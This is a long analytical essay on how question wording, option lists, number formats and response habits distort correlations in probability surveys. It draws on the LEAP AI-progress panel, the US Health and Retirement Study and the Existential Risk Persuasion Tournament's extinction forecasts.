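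The number of options on a list can even change the sign of a correlation. An option that most people consider 25% likely is below the even share on a list of three (33%) but above it on a list of five (20%). Respondents who tend to spread probability evenly would raise it along with other unlikely options on the shorter list, but would lower it while raising the unlikely options on the longer one.

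### Three scenarios for 2030

Partition dependence became part of a dispute about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Correlations across experts use only the disagreement, so they cannot show whether an individual expert thinks two uncertain outcomes would occur together.

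In one LEAP question, panelists divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The average expert gave 28% to slow and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Slow and rapid are both below the even share of 33%, so people who spread their answers more evenly would give more to both.

When experts divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress, the correlation between slow and rapid depends entirely on how much the experts differ on each of the three. Suppose the probabilities for slow and rapid each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their correlation is −0.5 if the standard deviation for moderate is also 10, zero if it is about 14, and 0.5 if it is about 17. A positive correlation would mean only that experts differ most on the moderate option, which might happen because some are more certain of moderate progress while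 others spread their probabilities across the options.

Even in the slowest scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the list of scenarios had no option for little or no progress. Bouchard argued that this could anchor respondents, leading them to treat substantial progress as the minimum.

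Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity that the question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The instructions said that some capabilities might advance faster than others. Murphy added that more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring, that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

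The reply shows that a sceptic could answer the question consistently, but anchoring can affect even people who understand the instructions. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that the modest figure for slow progress showed that most respondents did not think the scenario was far too high to be the lowest option. Bouchard answered that a high figure could also have been taken as evidence against bias, because respondents would then seem to have seen through the framing. Bouchard is right that answers to one version can't reveal the effect of the list. Measuring it would require giving a random half of the panel a second version with a "little or no progress" option.

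A list of options can influence answers even if the options later prove reasonable, so whether the slow scenario was too ambitious as a forecast is a separate question. Todd's finding that even AI experts underestimated recent progress makes the scenario look less extreme than Bouchard suggested.

### Probabilities or shares of a panel

The dispute also uncovered a clearer error. The report presented the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, but the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Bouchard raised the problem, and the blogger titotal worked out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

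Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it if it didn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%. Because the institute scores forecasts by squared error, the expert should answer 36% rather than 23%. If the institute used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares in the expert's view.

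The question thus combines expectations about AI with expectations about the panel. titotal points out that an expert who trusts the panel and gives rapid progress a 50% chance could write the same number as one who thinks panelists answer at random. Experts who expect more disagreement among panelists would tend to raise the shares for both slow and rapid progress. Their answers would look like an even spread of probability, or like greater uncertainty about AI.

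Some respondents probably answered a different question from the one asked. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted reading it as asking for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes from the panel. Others may have given their own probability of each scenario. The result is like a survey with several question frames, but unlike in the AI Impacts survey, there is no record of who answered which. Two other questions in the survey also asked for percentages of the panel, so people who took the wording literally may have done so each time, which would link their answers across questions.

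The institute asked about the panel partly because researchers can count votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, another co-author of the report, also argued that asking a stubborn expert what colleagues will say separates that expert's views from those of the panel. But titotal thinks one question cannot separate the two, and recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking which one the panel will most often choose, or how many panelists would agree if a given scenario came true.

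By 2 December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. But the correction changed only the description of the answers and could not show which question each expert had answered.

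The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) describes a later wave of the panel, in which panelists estimated when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would occur. Dates don't have to add up to 100%, so giving an early date for rapid progress doesn't automatically lower the answer for another scenario. Dates still depend on how the question is framed, as the 17-year gap in the AI Impacts survey shows.

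## Probability questions with known outcomes: the US Health and Retirement Study

Most of the forecasts discussed so far concern events still years away, so nobody can check whether the people who gave high probabilities had good reasons for them. The Health and Retirement Study (HRS) allows such a check. It has interviewed thousands of older Americans every two years since 1992. It asks them for the probabilities of many events, such as losing a job, leaving an inheritance or living to 75, and later interviews record what happened.

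Few other surveys have asked the same people for as many probabilities as the US Health and Retirement Study, though its questions aren't about AI. Respondents answer with a number from 0 ("no chance") to 100 (certain). Each of the seven waves from 2002 to 2014 had 22 to 38 such questions, and Giustinelli and colleagues count an average of 107 answers per respondent over that period.

Some differences between respondents' answers reflect real differences in their chances of survival. Hudomiet and Willis (2012), in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, compared people's 2002 answers about reaching a given age with deaths up to 2010. Survival rates predicted from the answers were close to the actual rates for respondents under 80, but too high for those over 80. The answers also varied with health and smoking in much the same way as actual survival did.

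### A common component in answers about 12 events

Bassett and Lumsdaine (2001), in *Probability Limits*, studied HRS answers about 12 events and found that each person's answers share a component unrelated to the events' true probabilities. They identified this component from the person's full set of answers, treating it as a constant that affects every answer, much like the method effect in the measurement model. Having 12 answers helps to separate the constant from the person's belief about each event, which is impossible with only one. If someone is 15 points above average on 11 questions, being 15 points above average on the twelfth is little evidence about that event.

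Correcting for the common component helped little overall. Answers about work plans and transfers between generations, such as inheritances, did become more informative, and predictions of later outcomes improved in samples where respondents may not have fully understood the question. The results were probably mixed because the correction removes everything a person's answers share, including what is true. A healthy, wealthy person has good reason to give high probabilities of living to 75, leaving an inheritance and working past 62.

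Kézdi and Willis (2003), in *Who Becomes A Stockholder?*, extended the idea by measuring how strongly each question was related to a common factor. They extracted the factor from the answers in all five waves between 1992 and 2000, without specifying which events were good or bad.

| Event | Correlation with the common factor, range across waves |
|---|---|
| Leaving an inheritance of more than $10,000 | 0.55 to 0.58 |
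| Living to 75 | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Income keeping up with inflation | 0.44 to 0.46 |
| Sunny weather tomorrow | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Double-digit inflation | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Economic depression | −0.15 to −0.13 |
| Losing one's job | −0.19 to −0.15 |
| Health problems that limit work | −0.28 to −0.24 |

The squares of these correlations imply that the common component accounts for about a third of the variance in answers about inheritance, but only 1% to 3% for sunny weather and about 2% for a depression.

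People who gave higher probabilities to good events tended to give lower ones to bad events. This is evidence against a simple preference for high numbers, which would raise the answers for both. The correlations are stronger for good events, so such a preference could still play a part, but the subject matter could also explain the difference.

Kézdi and Willis call the factor an index of optimism but say they are unsure what it measures. Its average in 1992 ranged from −0.76 standard deviations among people who rated their health as poor to 0.56 among those who rated it as excellent. Self-rated health, education, wealth and demographic characteristics together accounted for 39% of the factor's variance. The link with health is hard to reconcile with the description of the common component as unrelated to true probabilities, because healthy people do live longer. The factor probably combines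 personal outlook with real differences in circumstances.

Personal circumstances matter less for forecasts about AI. Two people who give different probabilities of living to 75 may both be right, because their chances differ, whereas people who give probabilities of an AI catastrophe this century are all forecasting the same event. They may have different information, but a correlation among their answers cannot be explained by the event being more likely for some of them than for others.

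### The chance of a sunny day

In several waves, the HRS began its probability questions with a warm-up: "What do you think are the chances that it will be sunny tomorrow?" This looks like a good marker question, since it uses the same scale as the others but has nothing to do with a person's health or finances. Bassett and Lumsdaine used it in earlier work to look for persistent optimists and pessimists. Lillard and Willis (2001) report in *Cognition and Wealth* that people who thought sunshine likely also tended to give higher probabilities of good outcomes on other topics.

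But most people like sunshine, so their answers to this marker question may reflect their outlook as well as how they use numbers. A marker about a misfortune has the same weakness. Researchers who controlled for the sunshine marker might remove part of the outlook they wanted to study.

Kézdi and Willis compared the sunshine forecasts from 1994 and 2000 with records from the nearest weather station. After adjusting for the actual hours of sunshine, they classed about 57% of the forecasts as too sunny. Among 10,239 people, forecasting too much sun correlated at 0.15 with the common factor. The true correlation may be higher, since the nearest station was on average 50 miles away in 1994 and 130 miles away in 2000. Kézdi and Willis conclude that the factor is at least partly real optimism.

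The comparison with the weather rules out the explanation that people in sunny places are also healthier or richer. It can't distinguish optimism from a preference for high numbers, because either would make people overestimate the chance of a sunny day. A better test would correlate the sunny-day answer with the answers about bad events. People who expect sun probably favour high numbers if they also give higher probabilities of job loss and depression, and are probably optimists if they give lower ones. The signs in the table are indirect evidence of optimism.

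Kézdi and Willis (2014) later used the sunny-day answer in *Expectations, Aging, and Cognitive Decline* to measure optimism rather than how people use numbers. They left out people who had moved and adjusted for the month of the interview. As people aged, they became less optimistic about sunshine, the stock market and whether their income would keep up with inflation, but more optimistic about their chances of survival compared with life tables.

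The exception may reflect how people use probabilities more than their outlook. Grevenbrock et al. (2020), in *Cognition, Optimism, and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*, attribute the growing overestimation to answers that become less sensitive to the actual likelihood of survival. As people age, their chance of reaching the next target age falls faster than their answers do, so they appear more hopeful without having become so.

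### Who gives focal answers

Focal answers are common in the HRS. In the 1998 wave, Lillard and Willis found that 52% of answers were 0 or 100 and another 15% were 50. Many of the extreme answers are reasonable. For example, a person with no property or savings can be almost sure of leaving no inheritance.

The share of answers that are 50 depends heavily on the question. In the data Giustinelli and colleagues analyzed, it was 2% for receiving at least $2,500 from other people over ten years, 31% for health problems that limit work, and 34% for a rise in the stock market within a year. A habit of answering 50 can't explain most of these answers, because it would spread them more evenly across questions.

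Giustinelli and colleagues found coarser rounding among respondents with less education and lower scores on cognitive tests. People in their fifties or over 80 also rounded more coarsely than those in between. Highly educated AI researchers and experienced forecasters might therefore round less than HRS respondents, although nobody can have much practice at estimating the probability of human extinction.

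Very few people use only focal answers throughout a long questionnaire. Between 10% and 20% of respondents answered only 0, 50 or 100 on the 12 questions common to all waves, but only 4% to 6% did so on all the questions in a wave. A short survey can therefore make the habit look more common than it is.

People's tendency to give focal answers is only partly stable over time. Kézdi and Willis found that the share of each person's answers that were not focal correlated at 0.34 to 0.49 between one wave and the next, and at 0.27 between 1992 and 2000. Some of the instability is probably due to the survey not asking about the same events every time.

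### "Even chance" or "no idea"

Lillard and Willis interpret focal answers as a sign of imprecise beliefs. Hudomiet and Willis developed this idea into a model in which people have a range of possible probabilities in mind and report the one that seems most plausible. If no single value stands out, they answer 50.

The model can also explain answers of 0 and 100. Suppose someone considers every probability equally plausible, then hears of three similar cases that all ended well. The most plausible probability of a good outcome is now 100%, although the average of all possible values, weighted by plausibility, is 80%. A person who reports the most plausible value will therefore write 100. Someone who has heard of no cases still considers every value equally plausible and writes 50.

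Rounding is a simpler possible explanation for the 50s. Kleinjans and van Soest (2010), in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*, estimated how many 50s it could account for on four HRS questions. Someone who rounds to the nearest 50 answers 0 for a belief below 25% and 100 for a belief above 75%, so this rounding should produce 0s and 100s as well as 50s. Rounding explained almost all of the 50s on the questions about receiving an inheritance, leaving one of at least $10,000, and working full-time past 62.

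The exception was the question about health problems that limit work, which had too many 50s for the number of 0s and 100s. In figures from Giustinelli and colleagues, 31% of answers to that question were 50 and 15% were 0 or 100, compared with 8% and 52% for the question about leaving an inheritance of at least $10,000.

Since 2006, the HRS has asked respondents who answer 50 to the survival question whether they consider the two outcomes about equally likely or are "just unsure". Hudomiet and Willis report that about two thirds chose "just unsure". Kézdi and Willis report 70% for both the survival question and the stock market question.

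These results conflict less than they seem to. The follow-up covered survival and the stock market, not the three questions on which rounding worked well. Someone who thinks the chance is between 35% and 65% may also round to 50 and truthfully choose "just unsure", despite having some idea of the chance. So a 50 about one's own inheritance probably contains more information than a 50 about the stock market.

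How answers of 50 are interpreted matters a great deal for unlikely events. When respondents over 84 were asked for their percent chance of living to 100, 16% answered 50. Those answers alone add 8 percentage points to the group's average. Hudomiet and Willis found that, for very low or very high probabilities, their model, which treats such answers as a sign of uncertainty, came closer to actual mortality than a model that takes them at face value.

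### How a few 50s create a large correlation

Suppose 10% of a sample answers 50% to every risk. Everyone else gives answers that average 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and their answers to different risks are unrelated. The people who answer 50 are 45 points above the average of the others. If q is their share of the sample, any two risks correlate at:

ordinary r = q × 45² / (q × 45² + 5²)

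With q at 0.10, the correlation is 202.5 / 227.5 = 0.89, even though the answers of nine people in ten are unrelated and the tenth person may have no opinion at all.

The rank correlation is much lower, because it ignores how far 50 is from 5. If nobody else answers as high as 50 and the other answers contain no ties, it is:

rank r = 3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

| Share answering 50% to every risk | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
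|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 2% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4% | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.27 |

In the HRS, fewer than 10% of respondents always answer 50. According to Giustinelli and colleagues, no more than 4% in any wave used only 0, 50 and 100 with at least one 50 among them, and only some of these always answered 50. But even 1% would be enough to produce an ordinary correlation of 0.45. The share might also be higher in a short survey on an unfamiliar subject.

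The 50s produce a high correlation only if the same people give them for both risks. If 10% of people answer 50 to each risk, but only 30% of those who answer 50 to one also answer 50 to the other, the ordinary correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.20. It would be zero if answering 50 to one risk were unrelated to answering 50 to the other.

The effect also depends on the risks being small. If 10% of respondents always answered 50% and the rest averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 50% answers would create a correlation of only 0.02. Forecasts of human extinction are vulnerable to this effect because most answers are low.

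A high ordinary correlation with a low rank correlation suggests that a few extreme answers are responsible, so comparing the two is an easy check. However, the rank correlation is more sensitive to how people write very small probabilities. Dropping everyone who answers 50 would reduce both correlations to zero in this example, but in a real survey it would also exclude people who sincerely believe that several risks are as likely as not.

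### Correlated beliefs about the economy and one's own life

A survey of American adults of all ages shows how correlations among expectations hold up when researchers allow for noise. For *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) collected about 1,000 responses in July 2025 and another 1,000 in January 2026, 600 of them from earlier participants. Respondents used sliders to give ten expectations in random order. Seven were annual rates, such as stock returns, growth in home prices and inflation. The other three were the probabilities of losing a job, finding a new one after losing a job, and living to 75.

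Expected stock returns correlated at 0.43 with expected growth in national home prices, and expected inflation correlated at 0.45 with expected mortgage rates. Expected stock returns were almost unrelated to expectations about job security (−0.04) and living to 75 (0.04). Three factors accounted for 53% of the variation. The first mainly covered stocks and housing, the second interest rates and inflation, and the third wages, employment and life expectancy. One strong response habit affecting all ten answers would not produce such separate groups.

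Response style could still affect correlations between questions in the same format. The three probabilities allow a test like the one applied to Field's agree-disagree statements, because losing a job is bad, while finding a new one and living to 75 are good. The probabilities of the two good events correlated at 0.13 with each other. The probability of losing a job correlated at −0.16 with that of finding a new one and −0.15 with that of living to 75. Averaging 0.13 with the mean of the two negative correlations gives about −0.01, so there is no sign of a preference for high percentages.

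The seven rates offer no equally clear test. They all correlate positively with each other, at 0.10 to 0.47. That could be because some people move every slider further to the right, but it also makes economic sense for someone who expects high inflation to expect high interest rates and returns. Choukhmane and Earnest acknowledge that asking for a single figure can push answers upwards. They argue that this hardly affects correlations as long as the bias is about the same for everyone, but some people may overstate rates more than others. In pilot surveys, they also asked for distributions of possible values, which generally agreed with the single figures. That is somewhat reassuring, though a person could overstate in both formats.

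To measure noise, Choukhmane and Earnest asked about stock returns at the beginning and end of each session. The two answers correlated at 0.55 in the first round and 0.52 in the second. Since respondents presumably learned nothing about stocks in between, they treat the differences as noise. If the noise in the two answers is independent and equally large, its variance in each answer is half the variance of the difference between them. They calculated that noise accounted for 63% of the variation in how people's answers changed over the six months. Correcting for noise raised the correlation between the rounds from 0.34 to 0.58.

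The stock forecast is therefore more persistent after the correction. The correction doesn't test the correlations between different expectations, because only the stock question was repeated. If the question about national home prices is equally noisy, its correlation of 0.43 with the stock forecast would rise to about 0.8 without noise. But a lasting response style would affect both answers to the repeated question, so it would be counted as belief. The correction would therefore also raise a correlation caused by response style.

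Three questions about optimism as a personality trait provide better evidence for a shared disposition. Choukhmane and Earnest sorted respondents into three groups by their economic expectations, without using these questions. The "General Pessimists" averaged the 41st percentile on optimism, and the other two groups each averaged the 56th. A preference for high numbers does not explain this difference well, because the "Human Capital Optimists", who had high expectations for their own work and life expectancy, scored higher on optimism than the pessimists but gave lower figures for inflation (3.4% against 4.1%) and mortgage rates (6.3% against 7.6%).

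## Percentages or "1 in X": the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Two people who write 1% and 0.001% for the same risk are less than one percentage point apart, but the first figure is a thousand times the second. Forecasts of human extinction often fall in this range, and few people have any practice with probabilities this small. Number use (how people turn feelings into figures) could therefore matter much more for these forecasts than for most questions in the Health and Retirement Study.

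*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger says that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about the chance of AI causing human extinction, and then put it at about 15%. An equally hopeful person might have said 0.1%.

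### The tournament and its correlated forecasts

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts (Morris 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). Most of the experts worked on AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk. Participants first made forecasts in private, then discussed them in teams, where they could win prizes for useful explanations. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to about 5,000 or fewer.

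| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological and nuclear risks. Its announcement describes the forecasts as "highly correlated across topics" but gives no coefficient. Any coefficient would depend on whether it was calculated from raw percentages or their logarithms. With raw percentages, a few people who answer 30% or more would dominate it, as those who always answer 50% did in the earlier example. With logarithms, every tenfold difference counts equally.

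AI and nuclear war are the clearest pair of risks to compare. Extinction caused by AI is part of extinction from any cause, so forecasts of those two have to be related. The main tournament had no questions about extinction from pathogens, because its funders were concerned about spreading hazardous information, as Grilo (2024) notes in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

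The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked them for percentages, the median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then showed the same people ten events with known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each risk. The events included tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

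The median for all causes was 750,000 times lower in the "1 in X" format than in percentages, and the median for AI was 600,000 times lower. The ratio between the two medians changed far less, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes in percentages and 50% in the "1 in X" format. The graduates seem to have had a steadier sense of how the two risks compare than of how large either one is.

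On a logarithmic scale, a fall of this size affects correlations only if some people's answers fall further than others'. For example, if one graduate kept answering 1 in 20 for several risks and another switched to 1 in 15 million for all of them, their answers would differ by almost six orders of magnitude (powers of ten), even if both meant "very unlikely".

In further work, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents then chose the lowest one left. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have been trying to say that the risk is very low. Either way, they probably meant "as unlikely as anything on your list".

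The choice of examples can therefore determine the correlation between answers as well as their average. Suppose 20% of respondents choose the lowest example for every risk, while the rest average 1 in 100, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and no relation between their answers to different risks. Answers to any two risks then correlate at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale if the list ends at 1 in 10 million, but at 0.44 if it ends at 1 in 10,000, even though no respondent's beliefs have changed.

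### Format, examples and the ends of the scale

The follow-up survey changed the number format and added examples at the same time, so its result has several possible explanations.

The format itself may have had an effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a 5% risk as lower than a risk of 1 in 20. If so, someone who wants to express a certain feeling of danger would give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format, as the graduates did. But this evidence concerns numbers that people read rather than write, and a difference in feeling seems unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000. Convenience may matter more, since 1 in 15 million is easier to write than its equivalent, 0.0000067%.

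The examples may have drawn answers towards them. Karger demonstrated this by asking the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of around 1 in 50,000. Karger still considered it an open question whether examples improve estimates on average, and estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against a known frequency.

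Percentages also stop at 0, whereas the X in "1 in X" has no upper limit. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes evidence that people overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and attributes part of this to an "end-of-scale effect". Near 0, an answer can be too high by more than it can be too low. Suppose a person believes that a risk is 0.1% but makes errors of up to 2 percentage points in either direction, all equally likely, and writes 0 whenever the result would be negative. The average answer is then 0.55%, more than five times the belief. With errors of up to 4 points, it is 1.05%.

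This effect could also create correlation. People with a vaguer sense of small probabilities make larger errors, so they will tend to give higher estimates for every small risk. Their imprecision would then look like greater worry about all of these risks.

Being asked twice may also have affected the graduates' answers, because they had already answered in percentages. Some may have taken the second request, with its list of rare events, as a hint that their first answers were too high.

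A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would see mostly common events in the "1 in X" format, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The first group should give lower answers if the examples matter most, and the second group should if the format does. Karger's result with the shortened list already suggests that the examples matter somewhat, because several people's answers changed with the list while the format stayed the same.

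### Experiments on eliciting low probabilities

When the institute was planning its next studies in 2023, Morris wrote that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about them. On this view, asking people for such a probability raises their estimate of it. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters' judgments of very small probabilities are consistent, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth.

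The institute also considered asking only for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Respondents then don't have to write a number, so the way they use numbers can affect their answers less, but they do need to know something about the risk of lightning. Stan Pinsent, replying to the plan, suggested having people first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

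Pavel Atanasov, who works with the Forecasting Research Institute, leads a large experiment on how to ask for low and medium probabilities. By September 2024 the team had forecasts from a few hundred people, and some methods were producing more accurate forecasts than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's 2025 follow-up to the tournament, still lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

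As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the "1 in X" experiment with superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among them, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Both reasons are plausible, but superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions with probabilities between about 10% and 90%, which did little to prepare them to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. Another commenter pointed out that the original effect was six orders of magnitude, so a much smaller one could still matter. If superforecasters' answers fell by a factor of 1,000, their median for extinction caused by AI would be about 1 in 260,000.

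### A personal constant in every answer

A simple model shows how number use turns unrelated beliefs into correlated forecasts. Suppose the logarithm of each probability is the sum of a belief, which varies from risk to risk, and a constant that is the same for all of a person's answers:

log(probability) = belief about this risk + personal constant

With base-10 logarithms, a constant of 1 multiplies every probability by ten, and a constant of −1 divides it by ten. If beliefs about two risks are unrelated to each other and to the constant, the constant is the only thing the two answers have in common. When beliefs about both risks vary equally, the correlation is:

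r = variance of the constant / (variance of the constant + variance of belief)

If the constant has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude and belief has a standard deviation of 1, r is 2.25 / (2.25 + 1) = 0.69. In the measurement model, the constant is a shared method effect that accounts for 69% of the variance in each answer.

Those spreads are only illustrative, but they can be checked against the tournament's forecasts. Grilo converted the forecasts into annual risks and left out answers of exactly zero. The 95th-percentile answer was 489,000 times the 5th-percentile answer for extinction caused by AI, and 5,760 times for extinction caused by nuclear war. If the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve, the middle 90% covers 3.29 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 5.69 / 3.29 = 1.73 orders of magnitude for AI and 3.76 / 3.29 = 1.14 for nuclear war.

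The two questions have different spreads, so the correlation due to the constant is the constant's variance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, 1.73 × 1.14.

| Standard deviation of the constant | Factor for a person one standard deviation above average | r if belief has a standard deviation of 1 | r between AI and nuclear war, with the tournament's spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
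| 0.50 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1.50 | 32 | 0.69 | impossible |

The last row is impossible because a constant that varied by 1.5 orders of magnitude would make the nuclear answers vary by at least that much, and they vary by only 1.14. Even if differences in how people use numbers explained all the variation in the nuclear answers, they could produce a correlation of at most 0.66 between the nuclear and AI answers. More than half of the variance in the AI answers would have to come from something else, such as real disagreement about AI.

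This limit depends on the assumptions. Answers may not follow a bell curve, and a few extremely low ones could exaggerate the spread. Number use may also affect the less familiar risk more. Still, the table suggests that differences in number use could produce a correlation of about 0.5 only if forecasters with the same beliefs often gave answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. That seems possible for the graduates, whose median moved by almost six orders of magnitude, but it is a strong claim about people who spent four months on such forecasts.

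Differences between the experts and the superforecasters also add roughly 0.10 to the correlation in the whole sample, according to the formula for pooled question frames. The experts' median forecast is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The 0.10 figure is approximate because the expert medians for the two risks come from different specialists. Calculating the correlation within each group would remove this contribution.

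### Answers of exactly zero

Zero has no logarithm, so anyone who analyses the logarithms of the forecasts has to decide how to treat forecasts of zero. In Grilo's data, 7 of 163 forecasts for extinction caused by AI and 10 of 161 for nuclear extinction were exactly zero. Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros for AI and eight of the ten for nuclear extinction. Grilo supposes that they meant an astronomically low risk.

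Leaving these people out discards some of the most sceptical forecasters, but replacing their zeros with a tiny number can be worse. Suppose 4% of participants answer zero to both questions, the others average 1 in 1,000, and an analyst replaces each zero with 1 in a quadrillion, 12 orders of magnitude below that average. If the others' answers to the two questions are unrelated and have the spreads in Grilo's data, the correlation between the AI and nuclear war forecasts rises from 0 to 0.73. The rank correlation would be about 0.12.

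A few low answers can therefore dominate a correlation between logarithms, just as a few high answers can dominate a correlation between raw percentages. Researchers should compare both correlations with the rank correlation.

### Dividing by a reference risk

One apparent solution is to also ask about a reference risk, such as a large asteroid impact this century, and divide each person's other answers by their answer to that question. One forecaster might write 3% for an AI catastrophe and 0.3% for an asteroid impact. Another, with the same beliefs but a preference for smaller figures, might write 0.1% and 0.01%. Dividing gives 10 for both, since each rates the AI catastrophe as ten times as likely as the impact.

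In logarithms, division becomes subtraction, and the personal constant disappears:

log(AI / asteroid) = belief about AI − belief about asteroids

log(nuclear / asteroid) = belief about nuclear war − belief about asteroids

But both results now contain the belief about asteroids. A person who considers asteroids especially unlikely will get a high ratio for AI and a high ratio for nuclear war, even if their views on those two risks are unrelated. The statistician Karl Pearson described this problem with ratios in 1897 and called it spurious correlation. Its size follows from the earlier formula, with the belief about asteroids in place of the constant:

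r = variance of reference belief / (variance of reference belief + variance of belief about each risk)

If people disagree about asteroids as much as about AI and nuclear war, the ratios of their AI and nuclear war forecasts to their asteroid forecasts correlate at 0.50 even when all three beliefs are unrelated. If number use had a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and beliefs about each risk had a standard deviation of 1, the original answers would correlate at only 0.20, so the correction would raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.50. The correction helps only when people disagree less about the reference risk than they differ in number use, which is one reason to choose an event of known frequency as the reference.

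A researcher could also use two reference risks, dividing each person's AI forecast by their asteroid forecast and their nuclear war forecast by their volcanic eruption forecast. The two ratios would share no term, but each would contain extra variation from its own reference. If all four beliefs vary equally and beliefs about the references are unrelated to anything else, a true correlation of 0.6 between AI and nuclear war would appear as 0.3.

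Both versions also share a weakness with any marker question about a misfortune, because dividing by the answer removes part of a pessimist's outlook along with the effect of the way they use numbers.

### Extreme in the long run but not in the short run

A habit of writing large numbers should raise a person's forecasts for next year as well as for 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. This counts against a habit that raises all of a person's answers by the same amount.

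Another of the institute's projects, which brought together 22 people with very different views on AI risk, supports the same conclusion. The concerned group gave a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with 88% in the concerned group. They also gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, including extinction, compared with 40% in the concerned group. The sceptics were clearly willing to give large percentages about AI, including for disasters.

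These answers rule out some habits of using numbers more firmly than others. Suppose a habit multiplies a person's odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by ten. An answer of 1% would become 9%, and 50% would become 91%. Such a habit is hard to reconcile with close agreement on probabilities in the middle of the scale. But a person can understand what 30% means and have no idea how 0.1% differs from 2%, and a habit that affects only very small probabilities would not change those mid-scale answers.

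For the same reason, many short-range questions in the tournament are an imperfect test. Some asked for quantities, such as the cost of hydrogen in dollars per kilogram, and a preference for high percentages has no obvious effect on a price. Forecasters can also base short-range answers on recent trends and past frequencies rather than turn a vague feeling into a number. The institute also promised bonuses for accurate short-range forecasts, but it could not score a person's own forecast for 2100 in time for the money to matter.

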